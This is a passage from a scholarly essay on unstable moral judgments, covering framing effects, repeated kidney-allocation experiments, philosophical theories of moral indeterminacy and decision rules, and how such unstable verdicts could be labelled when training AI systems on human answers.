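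The participants also judged two variants of the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One variant gave the number of people who would die, and the other gave the number who would be saved. In the variant they saw first, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32 percent when they read about lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. The delay did not reduce this difference, just as it had not reduced the order effect. Forty percent of the philosophers said that they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and a related moral principle before the experiment, but order influenced them about as much as it did the other philosophers.

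This counts against the idea that haste causes the general frame effect. It is less informative about individual departures from the trend, which could have shrunk in the reflective group without changing its averages. An extra 49 seconds is also little time to deliberate on a question that philosophers have debated for decades. But the finding about stable opinions weakens one possible argument for hidden true values, because a person's assurance that she has a settled view is poor evidence that her answers will stay the same when the question is presented differently.

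In the same experiment, participants' answers to the second variant were closer to those people usually give to the first, as if they had carried over their first response. Anyone who shows both wordings in quick succession will therefore underestimate how much people's answers differ between them, and may mistake the similarity for convergence on a true value.

### Repeated kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues analysed data from 19 people in a first experiment and 52 in a second. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two kidney patients, and six of these choices appeared in every session. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. In the second experiment, participants gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time in the easy cases and 86 to 88 percent of the time in the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same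 answer every time in all six cases.

After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and had a button to go back. Participants used it in fewer than 2 percent of trials, so accidental selections probably explain few of the reversals. The button would not have helped a person who had just misjudged a weight, since she would still think her answer was right.

Inattention does not explain much either. In the controversial cases, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in one case. This does not show that extra time makes answers less stable, because people choose how long to spend and take longer when they are torn.

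Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session separately and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs, only slightly more than the 73 percent for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement arises because each model was fitted to only 60 answers. Even when the researchers simulated respondents who always followed one fixed rule, two models of the same respondent agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. It would also be useful to simulate respondents with fixed weights and realistic noise, because noise also makes the fitted weights vary between sessions.

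### A larger study of instability

Keswani and colleagues ran a similar experiment with far more people. They invited participants to five sessions, about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three. Each patient had eight features, including years gained, years waited, dependents and past crimes. Each person judged the six repeated comparisons about six to ten times.

In the two easiest of the six comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. In one of these, patient A had waited nine years to B's seven, could work longer hours and had no criminal record. Patient B had more dependents, had a lower risk of rejecting the kidney and stood to gain 15 years, compared with 10 for A.

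Participants departed from their own more frequent choice 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often in harder comparisons. Their answers were less consistent than these figures may suggest. Someone who chooses A 80 percent of the time will contradict herself in 32 percent of pairs of answers (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would depart from her more frequent answer 34 percent of the time on average, not 50 percent, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. At 20 percent on the least stable comparison, the average participant was therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin.

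People who spread their weight over many features were also less stable, as were, to a modest extent, those who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues argue from these associations that instability is more than random noise. The association with difficulty does not establish this, because noise of constant size reverses a verdict most easily when the patients' scores are close. That association may also be partly built into their measure. They call a case difficult for a person if her estimated weights give the two patients similar scores, but the standard model estimates smaller weights for noisier people, so every case will look difficult for them. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall length, and still found that participants were more stable when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43 in the controversial cases).

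Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their repeated verdicts were and once by how similar the models fitted to their separate sessions were.

| Repeated verdicts | Session models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, after starting with more features |
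| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their weights |

Splitting at the median would class roughly half of any sample as unstable, so the table does not show how common each type is in general. It suggests that one explanation will not fit everyone. The 55 people whose verdicts changed while their models stayed much the same behaved like Clara, whose weights are fixed but whose answers are noisy. Dora would look similar if her range stayed the same from week to week.

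The 153 people whose verdicts and fitted weights were both unstable are the best candidates for having no underlying preference, since they seem to have weighed the features differently each time. But a lot of noise around constant weights could produce the same instability. Keswani and colleagues report that the measured change in this group's weights grew strongly over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74), but that measure is a running total, so it can only rise.

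Predictions give better evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. When the researchers trained a model on one session's answers from people in this group, its errors became more frequent over the later sessions in three cases out of four. Independent noise around fixed weights would cause errors at the same rate after a week as after a day. Agreement between models from different sessions also fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). At least some of this instability therefore seems to be gradual change, which belongs to the person-and-case term, not the remainder.

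The people who simplified their decisions over time may have grown tired and ignored features they care about, in which case their early answers are the better guide to their values. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making choices, in which case their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues consider both possibilities and acknowledge that choices alone do not show why people changed.

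Asking people how much weight they give each feature may not settle the matter, because people can evidently choose consistently without describing accurately how they choose. Among participants who completed all five sessions, those with stable verdicts gave importance ratings that matched their choices somewhat less well than the others' did. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the stable participants named features they rarely used.

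None of these analyses can isolate the remainder, because the layout changed at every repeat, so its effects are mixed with occasion noise. Eight features and two positions allow 80,640 layouts, so a participant would almost never have seen the same one twice. Sorting the answers by which patient was on the left, or by which feature came first, would partly address this by showing whether individuals responded to these differences consistently.

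### Which predictions researchers have tested

Only the prediction about repetition has been tested thoroughly on moral cases. People do change their verdicts when the wording stays the same, and in the kidney studies they do so mainly when the patients' scores are close. All three readings are compatible with this pattern. It is some evidence against an extreme constructive reading, on which a question could produce any verdict in any case, but participants in those studies saw no wording designed to push them towards an unpopular patient.

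Studies have partly tested the prediction about deliberation, at the level of groups. None of these studies sweetened an option while allowing people to decline to choose, or showed people their own conflicting answers and asked which they stood by. The kidney studies required a choice every time. Researchers have recorded indecision about moral cases and tested sweetening in forced-choice and free-choice experiments on money and goods, but without also varying the moral wording.

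### A design that would combine the tests

In a crossed design, every participant judges every combination of the conditions, so the researcher can compare the same person's responses across them. For the kidney case, the conditions could be two wordings, two answer formats (forced choice and free) and two versions of patient A (plain, or sweetened with an extra half year). The free format would offer "equal claims" and "cannot decide" as separate answers, to distinguish people like Emil, who is exactly indifferent, from people like Dora. With six different gains for A and five repeats of everything, each participant would make 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 240 judgments.

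That number is manageable, since 29 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants completed 600. The researcher would need to spread the judgments over several weeks and mix them with unrelated cases, so that people do not repeat answers they remember. She would keep the layout fixed, or change it only according to a plan. She should also check beforehand that people who see both wordings side by side agree that the wordings describe the same patients. Since Landy and colleagues found that moral verdicts can reverse between answer formats, she should estimate the effect of each wording separately for the forced and the free format.

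Halfway through, a random half of the participants would receive arguments for each patient and a day to think them over. In the final session, everyone would see pairs of their own conflicting answers and say which one was a mistake, or that both were acceptable. The researcher would randomize which answer appeared first. This step has to come last because people who have seen their contradictions will try to avoid them.

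The analysis would first estimate the general frame effect from all participants and remove it. It would then compare each person's reversals between wordings with their reversals within a wording, as in the formula above. Five repeats are too few to make this comparison separately for each case. If a person chooses A about half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points for each wording and 32 points for the difference between them. The researcher would have to combine each person's responses across the six gains and fit one curve per wording.

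Our invented respondents would respond differently to these tests. If forced to choose, Dora would change her verdict with the wording when A gained between 8 years 8 months and 12 years. If allowed to decline, she would answer "cannot decide" across much the same range, and an extra half year would rarely change that. Her other verdicts would not change with the wording. Clara would seldom decline. Shown her conflicting answers in the 10-year case, she would reject the verdict for B, whichever answer she saw first, because her fixed weight of 0.53 favours A. The researcher could predict this from her answers about other gains if the distortions of the two wordings roughly cancel. Felix would also seldom decline, but the answer he kept would depend more on which one he saw first than on his earlier choices.

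Real people probably fit more than one reading. Someone might consistently decline to answer over a certain interval, which suggests imprecise values, while the wording moves the edges of that interval, which suggests error or construction as well. The design would still show how much of her instability disappears when she is free to decline, how much disappears with thought, and how much remains despite both.

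A cheaper experiment could answer part of the question by adapting the protocol of Keswani and colleagues, who showed each repeated comparison twice per session. Keeping the layout identical for both showings in some sessions and reversing it in others would separate the effect of layout from occasion noise. Adding a "cannot decide" button in half of the sessions would show whether the people who use it are the ones who contradict themselves when it is missing.

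## Whether unstable judgments show that a moral question has no answer

Suppose the crossed experiment shows clearly that Dora's values are imprecise. She declines to rank the two kidney patients whenever she can, and neither an extra half year for A nor a day of thought changes that. The researcher has then learned that Dora's values do not settle who should get the kidney, but not whether anything else does. The case itself is morally indeterminate only if nothing does.

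### From a person's values to the moral facts

How strongly unstable judgments suggest that a moral question has no answer depends on what makes a moral verdict true. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, which we try to get right when we make moral judgments. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, considers a strong version of realism, on which these facts don't depend at all on how anyone thinks about them. A realist of this kind can accept everything the researcher found out about Dora and still think that A should get the kidney. Similarly, some participants in Halevy and colleagues' experiment could not rank two shapes by size, even though one was larger.

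Stable verdicts don't show that there is an answer either. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longest will reach the same verdict however the case is worded, even if there is no correct way to weigh years of life gained against years spent waiting.

The opposite extreme is the view that a person ought to do whatever her own values favour. On that view, if Dora's values leave the case open, there is no fact about what she ought to do. But unstable verdicts alone don't show that a person's values leave the case open. Clara's verdicts also change with the wording, yet there is a fact about what she ought to do, because her weight is fixed at 0.53. Before concluding that there is no such fact for a person, we would have to know which reading of the remainder is true of her. Schoenfield also mentions a theory of vague words on which the truth of a claim depends largely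 on how the case strikes the speaker at that moment. If we extended it to morality, Dora would be right both times, and a change of wording would change the answer.

Expressivists take a position between these extremes. They hold that moral judgments express practical attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not primarily describe anything. Many still want to speak of moral truth, so they have to explain what it means for a moral question to lack a true answer. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, proposes that an act is determinately wrong if and only if, for every reasonable inquirer, "it is wrong" is the only stable verdict she could in principle reach through inquiry. A verdict is stable if it would survive every further change to her moral outlook that she would regard as an improvement, such as learning more facts or losing a bias.

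Changing one's answer between two questionnaires isn't instability in this sense, since nobody thinks that reading a differently worded form improves her outlook. Where long deliberation would lead matters much more. Suppose Felix would end up firmly favouring A if he began with one wording and firmly favouring B if he began with the other, and would regard every step on either path as an improvement. Gamester counts such a case as indeterminate, and if Felix is a reasonable inquirer, it is indeterminate for everyone. The same holds if two reasonable people would each settle permanently on a different patient. For an expressivist like Gamester, the deliberation test therefore bears directly on whether the kidney case has an answer, although a day of thought falls well short of all possible inquiry. For a realist, the test provides at best indirect evidence.

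### The argument that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose experiments with Rehren came up earlier, draws a different conclusion from framing effects. His target is moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps, which in paraphrase are:

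1. If we form moral intuitions in conditions that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they need support from other beliefs to be justified.
2. Where framing affects intuitions, they are unreliable.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many conditions.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So in those conditions our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument but objects that the next two leave out the size of the effects. No way of forming beliefs is perfect, and we still trust our eyes even though we sometimes misperceive things. Whether we should trust a verdict depends on how likely the person would have been to give the opposite one if the frame alone had been different. Sinnott-Armstrong himself suggests that a belief is unjustified if the chance of error is as high as 45 percent.

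Demaree-Cotton estimates the chance that a different frame would have changed a person's judgment by subtracting the percentages that experimenters report for each frame. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. Participants judged the lie three times, with the buyer as a stranger, then an acquaintance, then a friend, or in the reverse order. When the stranger came first, 88 percent rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, and when the friend came first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that 22 percent of people would have answered differently in the other order. Across the studies she collected, she estimates that an average of 80 percent would have given the same answer under either frame. She thinks this is probably reliable enough for a belief to be justified until there is a reason to doubt it.

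Like her hypothetical example, this method assumes that nobody moves against the trend. Without that assumption, between 22 and 46 percent of participants in the car experiment could have changed their answers. But people who would change their answer are wrong under only one of the two frames. If each frame is equally common, 22 percent switching produces an error rate of 11 percent, and 46 percent produces 23 percent, still well below Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold. These are minimum rates, because people who give the same answer under both frames may be wrong both times. Demaree-Cotton's figures show how often the frame matters, but to say how often people are right, we also need an independent way to identify correct answers.

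She raises two further difficulties herself. First, a rate of 20 percent could mean that each of a person's verdicts has a one-in-five chance of depending on the frame, or that a fifth of people have verdicts that always depend on it. Second, several frames may be at work at once outside the laboratory. If each of five frames had an independent 20 percent chance of deciding the verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 67 percent. Nobody had studied such combinations when she wrote.

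She also suspects that the published effects are larger than those in everyday life, because many of the experiments use strange dilemmas about which people have no strong opinions. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau doubts that any rewording could shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child. These points are a reasonable defence of moral intuitions in general, but they give little support to judgments about the kidney case, which is itself a dilemma.

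### Whether there is an answer to miss

A judgment can be unreliable only if the question has a correct answer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Demaree-Cotton both assume that it does when they infer that someone who gives opposite verdicts must be wrong at least once and right at most once. If the case is indeterminate, the number of correct verdicts depends on one's theory of indeterminacy. Some philosophers think that claims about borderline cases are neither true nor false, so neither of Dora's verdicts is true. A few think that such claims are both true and false, so each verdict is both. Others keep standard logic and hold that exactly one verdict is correct, although there is no fact about which one.

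Indeterminacy doesn't seem to explain people's unstable verdicts better than error does. People waver most in close cases, which are also the most likely to have no answer, but random noise would produce the same pattern. Indeterminacy also can't explain why people judge pulling the lever in the trolley problem more leniently when a questionnaire describes it as saving five people. The direction of that effect needs a psychological explanation, which would presumably apply whether or not the moral question has an answer.

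Other findings fit poorly with the idea that people waver because the question has no answer. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, some participants changed sides even on whether a surgeon should kill a patient for his organs, which few people would call an open question. In the kidney comparison that split Boerstler and colleagues' participants almost evenly, the average participant still usually chose the same patient each time, so most of them behaved as though the case had an answer.

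Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes a similar problem for realists who use vagueness to explain why people disagree about ethics. It may be vague whether a one-year-old cat is still a kitten, but people soon agree that it is a borderline case. If a moral question were vague, we would expect thoughtful people to agree that it was. People whose verdicts reverse instead give a definite answer each time. Some realists reply that many apparent moral disagreements are only failures to reach a shared verdict, but that reply does not apply when the same person gives opposite verdicts.

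A better test would compare the cases on which different people waver. On a realist view, a gap in the moral facts is the same for everyone. Suppose Dora is unsure when A would gain between 8 years 8 months and 12 years, while another respondent is unsure only between 14 and 17 years. At most one of these ranges could match a gap in the moral facts, and the difference between them must come from the two people's own values or errors. For a realist, then, instability specific to one person is weak evidence that the question itself has no answer.

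### How a moral question could lack an answer

Moral indeterminacy might exist regardless of what unstable judgments show. Some cases involve a gradual scale. In Schoenfield's example, a father named Darryl, watching his two-year-old daughter in a park, may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is hard to believe looking away becomes wrong at an exact second. Other cases involve a conflict between values. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, models these with a weighted average of two values, the same formula that gives our kidney patients their scores. In this model, putting all the weight on one value is determinately wrong, but within some middle range there is no fact about which weight is correct. Chang disagrees and explains such conflicts by parity. Philosophers have four main accounts of cases like these.

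The least dramatic account is that there is always an answer, but we cannot know it. Timothy Williamson argues that even "bald" has a sharp boundary at some exact number of hairs. The number depends on how the whole community uses the word, and shifts in usage too small to notice would change it, so nobody can know what it is. Likewise, the kidney case might have exactly one correct weight that nobody could discover. This would be permanent ignorance, not moral indeterminacy. As Williams notes in *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), this account has the advantage of requiring no new theory of choice, because we could treat the case like any other in which we are unsure what to do. But "wrong" doesn't seem to change its meaning with usage as "bald" does. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine a planet whose inhabitants use moral words according to principles quite unlike ours. Visitors from Earth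 would think that these people disagreed with them about what is wrong, not that they were talking about something else. If the meaning of "wrong" is that stable, Williamson's explanation of our ignorance does not work for it.

Another account attributes moral vagueness to our language. We have never settled what "permissible" means, so several precise meanings fit our usage equally well, and some claims are true on one and false on another. This is attractive because it explains moral vagueness in the same way as the vagueness of "red", without supposing that anything in the world is unsettled. Schoenfield objects with a story about Cheryl, who is agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives Cheryl survey data on how her community uses the word, and she is relieved to find that it covers her case. A realist can't think that usage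 data settle what Cheryl may do, even though they might well settle whether an apple counts as red.

Schoenfield argues that if a moral word kept the same unsettled meaning however people used it, it would stay vague even if everyone agreed about every case, so its vagueness would no longer come from our language. She concludes that if strong realism is true and there is moral vagueness, the moral facts themselves are vague, and would remain so even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. The main support for this account is that its rivals fail, at least for realists. The main objection is that many philosophers find it hard to understand how facts could be unsettled in themselves. Schoenfield does not try to answer them, and she acknowledges that they could use her argument to reject either strong realism or moral vagueness.

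Expressivists can avoid this dispute about the world. According to Gamester, to think that the kidney case is indeterminate is to think that, given the correct moral principles, the non-moral facts do not warrant a verdict either way. This explains why further research on the two patients would seem pointless. But Gamester also counts permanent disagreement between reasonable people as indeterminacy, so the account may make far too many moral questions indeterminate. Gamester replies that we can be stricter about who counts as reasonable, but then how many moral questions are indeterminate depends on a standard that the account does not specify.

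### Choosing when there is no fact about what one ought to do

A doctor with one kidney to transplant has to choose a recipient, whichever account is right. Williams surveys three kinds of advice for such cases. The simplest is to treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty and choose the option with the highest expected value. But then even the slightest improvement to one option would break any tie. Someone torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity will still be torn if one of them would receive an extra penny.

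Other advice depends on revising the logic of truth. If it is neither true nor false that the doctor may give the kidney to A, and likewise for B, she might conclude that she may give it to neither, which doesn't help her choose. She does better to allow herself anything that is not truly impermissible. Williams shows that this rule is too lenient. Suppose you have promised to bring someone a blue object, and you have a blue spoon and a fork on the border between blue and green. Bringing the fork isn't truly impermissible, but you should obviously bring the spoon. If truth comes in degrees, you can avoid this problem by choosing the option that is permissible to the highest degree.

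Williams's own proposal also lets a person choose any option that is not determinately wrong, but he defends it differently, arguing that nobody can criticise the choice without taking sides on the question that has no answer. He adds that the person has to make up her mind, which involves more than picking one of two equally good cereals. If she votes for a candidate because of what may or may not have been a promise, she resolves to treat such words as a promise in future. Although bringing the fork would be allowed, a good person would bring the spoon, because that is the only reliable way to do what is permissible. Williams thinks such decisions leave us uneasy, even when we stand by them, because we know we could just as easily have decided the other way.

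Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, calls an acceptable way of making a vague matter precise a "sharpening". An option is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every sharpening, and indeterminately permissible if it is permissible on only some. One rule allows only the determinately permissible options if there are any, and otherwise allows every indeterminately permissible one. Bales found a counterexample to an earlier version of this rule.

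In Bales's example, Alice is about to enter a strange cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be Alice. She can arrange for that person to receive $20,000, to receive $1, or to watch her brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice cares about her own money but not about strangers' money. She wants Bob to have money if she will be there to see it, and otherwise wants him to be poor. If the person who comes out is Alice, Bob's windfall is best, followed by the $20,000 and then the $1. If not, the $20,000 and the $1 are equally good, and Bob's windfall is worst. The $1 is tied for best on one sharpening, so the rule allows Alice to choose it. Choosing it would be absurd, because the $20,000 is never worse and may be much better.

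The same example counts against a rule that Bales finds in the work of Susanna Rinard, on which there is no fact about whether an indeterminately permissible option is worth choosing. There clearly is such a fact about the $1. Bales concludes that we should never choose an option if another is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. He offers two rules that respect this principle:

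- Modest allows every determinately permissible option and every indeterminately permissible one that no other option beats in this way.
- Cardinal Hedging adds up each option's value across all sharpenings and requires the option with the highest total.

Modest and Cardinal Hedging differ mainly over compromises. If an option is second best on every sharpening, Modest forbids it, while Cardinal Hedging may require it because it is never very bad. Bales leaves the choice between the rules to the reader.

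### Two rules applied to the kidney case

Suppose the range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 now describes morality itself and not just Dora's values, so that each weight in the range is one sharpening. B scores 6 throughout. If A would gain 10 years, A scores 2 + 8w, which averages 6. (With infinitely many weights we have to compare averages, not totals.)

| Years A would gain | A is better at weights | Modest | Cardinal Hedging |
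|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | None in the range | B | B |
| 9 | Above 0.57 | Either | B |
| 10 | Above 0.50 | Either | Either |
| 10.5 | Above 0.47 | Either | A |
| 12.5 | All in the range | A | A |

Under Cardinal Hedging, an extra half year makes the doctor choose A, just as it would for Emil, who had a weight of exactly 0.5. This counts against the rule if a small bonus should leave a hard choice open. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing both patients' scores by w, or by 1 − w, never changes which patient is ahead at a given weight, but it can change which is ahead on average. In the 10-year case, dividing by w puts B ahead on average, and dividing by 1 − w puts A ahead. Bales acknowledges that anyone who adopts the rule has to explain where its values come from.

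Modest avoids these problems but allows decisions that make no sense together. Suppose that in January A would gain 10.5 years, and a form that emphasizes waiting leads the doctor to choose B. In February she has another kidney and a new pair of patients with the original prospects. This time the form emphasizes years of life, and she chooses the patient who would gain 10 years. Modest allows each decision. Together the two kidneys provide 16 years of life to patients who have waited a total of 8 years. The opposite decisions would have provided 16.5 years to patients who had also waited a total of 8, so the doctor has chosen the worse combination at every weight in the range. Dora had the same problem earlier with a single pair of patients.

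One solution is to apply the rule to whole plans, since no sharpening makes this combination permissible. Another is Williams's requirement that each choice bind later ones. By choosing B in January, the doctor commits herself to a weight below about 0.47, so she has to choose B again in February. If she later gives a kidney to a patient who would gain 11 years, she also commits herself to a weight above 0.44. After enough decisions she will have a nearly precise weight, but she will have made it rather than discovered it. It will also depend on which cases came first and how they were worded, so the wording of the January form could influence every later allocation.

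### Settling the matter by convention

A doctor who worries about such influences might toss a coin. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, suggests that we prefer coins to arbitrary personal choices because everyone can see that the coin is unbiased, while even the person choosing may doubt her own motives. But tossing a coin for each kidney would produce the doctor's bad combination one time in four. She could prevent both bias and inconsistency by drawing one weight at random and using it for every patient.

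Dougherty's main proposal is that people can sometimes create an answer together. In a neighbourhood without noise rules, a loud party is clearly acceptable at 8 pm and clearly unacceptable at 3 am, but at 11:30 pm it may be indeterminate whether the music should stop. If the residents unanimously agree that parties may continue until midnight, they give up any complaint about earlier noise and become obliged to stop at midnight. Their agreement makes it determinate what hosts may do.

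A formal agreement isn't always necessary. Suppose one resident arbitrarily ends a party at midnight and others follow her example. If the neighbours merely put up with the noise, nothing changes morally. But if they come to accept midnight as the local rule, and everyone knows they do, Dougherty thinks they have made the same commitments they would have made at a meeting.

The proposal has limits. Accepting an unjust convention does not usually cancel anyone's claims, especially if an oppressed group accepts it only because its members have learned to defer to others. A majority can't give up an objecting minority's claims unless the minority accepts majority rule or stayed silent when it could easily have spoken. A convention can make an act permissible only if the indeterminacy comes from the claims of people who can give them up. In Dougherty's example, no agreement can make it determinately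 permissible to end the life of a fetus that is a borderline case of a person, though a community could bind itself not to do so.

The kidney case meets some of these conditions. Most of the competing patients are adults, who could agree to a published rule, such as a weight of 0.5, before anyone knew which of them it would favour. But new patients join the list all the time, and some will know from the start that the rule counts against them. Joining the list could count as accepting the rule, just as people take on an institution's duties when they choose to enter it. This argument is less convincing when a patient has no other way of getting a kidney.

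## How to label cases that have no stable verdict

A hospital can settle the 10-year case by publishing a rule. A company that trains an AI system on people's answers usually has only a table of cases and answers, and it must choose a label for each case, which is the output it wants the system to learn. If respondents give the kidney to A under one wording and to B under another, the right label isn't obvious.

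### What a label does in training

A model that predicts verdicts gives each case a probability p that the verdict is A. Training compares p with the label and adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, most often the log loss:

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here q is the share that the label assigns to A. If the label is simply "A", q is 1 and the loss approaches 0 as p approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With a soft label of 0.5, the loss is lowest when p is also 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. Training pulls the model towards the label whether or not the label records anything real about people's values.

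| Label | In the 10-year case | Reading that supports it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | "A", if most answers were A | Error, if the distortions cancel | How many answers went the other way |
| Soft label | "50% A, 50% B" | Error or construction, if the aim is to predict answers | Why the answers differ |
| Set-valued label | "A or B" | Imprecise values | Which way people lean when they have to choose |
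| "Undecided" label | "Cannot decide" | Imprecise values | The lean, and the reason for the indecision |
| Verdict stored with its frame | "A, under the 'years' wording" | No underlying preference | A verdict for any other wording |
| No label | The company removes the case | No underlying preference | The hard case itself |

### Two cases with the same soft label

A soft label can be the same whether respondents have settled views and disagree or all change their verdicts with the wording. Suppose that in one case half of the respondents always choose A and half always choose B. In another, everyone chooses A when the wording emphasizes years of life and B when it emphasizes waiting, and the two wordings appear equally often. Both cases get a soft label of 0.5, and the lowest log loss a model can reach on either is 0.693.

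Recording who gave each answer, and under which wording, separates the two cases. The table shows the lowest average loss a model can reach, depending on the information it has. It also includes a case where the wordings affect half of the people in the opposite way to the other half, and one where everyone answers at random.

| | Case only | Case and person | Case and frame | Case, person and frame |
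|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disagreement | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Everyone follows the frame the same way | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Half follow the frame, half go against it | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Everyone answers at random | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When a frame shifts everyone's verdicts in the same way, the cause is a general frame effect, which an analyst can subtract. The remainder looks like the third row, and an analyst can detect it only in a dataset that records both person and frame. The company also needs each person to answer more than once under each frame, because otherwise a model could memorise every answer and reach a loss of 0 in the bottom row too.

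Recent work on labelling has begun to separate these sources. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that variation is either noise or signal. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split variation into parts due to the case, the annotator and the occasion. They used a dataset in which four annotators looked at 500 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

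The result depended on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus, differences between sentence pairs mattered most (a standard deviation of 0.74, against 0.30 between annotators). When they counted only labels that the same annotator later rejected, differences between annotators mattered most (1.19) and those between sentence pairs were close to zero (0.05). They suggest merging the labels when the cases explain most of the variation, and modelling people individually when the annotators do. But their equations have no term for the frame, so a reversal like Ana's would count as occasion noise.

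### Majority verdicts and soft labels

A majority verdict gives the right label for someone like Clara, whose hidden weight favours A, if the two wordings appear equally often. With the noise assumed earlier, 59 percent of her answers are then for A. If three in four questions emphasise waiting, only 45 percent are for A and the majority label is wrong. A soft label of 0.59 would predict her answers better than a plain "A", but on the error reading it describes her values less accurately, because they favour A outright.

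Soft labels are a good summary of a population whose members disagree, but they are harder to interpret as a summary of one person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that when an annotator prefers one reply in 75 percent of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. It objects to doing the same when the annotator has no preference, or when her choices follow the wording or order of the question.

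### Recording more than one acceptable verdict

If Dora's values permit either patient, the most accurate label for the 10-year case is the set containing both, which her forced answers don't reveal. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking people to rate text for qualities such as toxicity. Raters either pick a single option or select every option they find reasonable. The paper proves that even if raters never make mistakes, their single picks don't determine which sets they would have selected, unless every possible set has its own option.

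The kidney case shows why. If 100 people accept both patients and pick one at random, about 50 will choose A. If 50 people accept only A and 50 accept only B, exactly 50 will choose A. Adding an "either" option separates the groups, because everyone in the first would choose it and nobody in the second would.

A label can also be a set of probabilities instead of a set of verdicts. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) treat the share of annotators who chose the most popular label as that label's minimum probability. If 70 percent choose A, the label becomes every probability for A from 0.7 to 1. They train a model to make a cautious prediction, which minimises the highest loss that any probability in the set would produce, and an optimistic one, which minimises the lowest. For this case taken alone, the cautious prediction settles at 0.7 and the optimistic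 one approaches 1. The gap of about 0.3 measures how much the annotations left open. In tests that included real disagreement among annotators, the method balanced accuracy and calibration well compared with competing methods.

Wang and Chau compute these sets from soft labels, so the sets can't restore information missing from the labels. Stable disagreement and a shared frame effect, each with a soft label of 0.5, would produce the same set. That set would also be lopsided, running from 0.5 to 1 for whichever patient the tie-breaking rule picked. To learn which verdicts Dora's values allow, someone has to ask her.

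### Indecision as a third answer

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues turned theories of indecision from philosophy, psychology and economics into mathematical models. They asked people to choose between kidney patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. In a pilot with 15 questions, 60 participants had to choose a patient, while another 62 could choose to flip a coin instead.

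A developer who discards undecided answers or splits them evenly can get a different result from one who forces a choice. In the pilot, participants who had to choose picked the more popular patient in 751 of 900 answers, or 83 percent. Participants who could also choose a coin flip picked that patient 581 times, the less popular one 74 times and the coin 275 times. Discarding the coin flips raises the more popular patient's share to 89 percent, while counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77 percent. To reach 83 percent, about 71 percent of the flips would have to go to the more popular patient. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would rather flip a coin still tend to pick that patient when they have to choose.

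In one example, two patients who needed a kidney were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. A dataset of forced choices would show a strong preference for the patient who drank less, even though most people apparently thought one extra drink a week shouldn't decide who got the kidney.

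McElfresh and colleagues then tried to work out when people decline. Their models give each patient i a score u(i), a weighted sum of the patient's features. Each of the three possible answers gets a score too, computed from u and a threshold λ. Under the "small difference" rule, for instance, the score for choosing patient 1 is u(1) − u(2), the score for choosing patient 2 is u(2) − u(1), and the score for flipping a coin is λ. Random noise enters each score and the person gives the highest-scoring answer, so

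P(answer r) = exp(S(r)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + exp(S(coin))]

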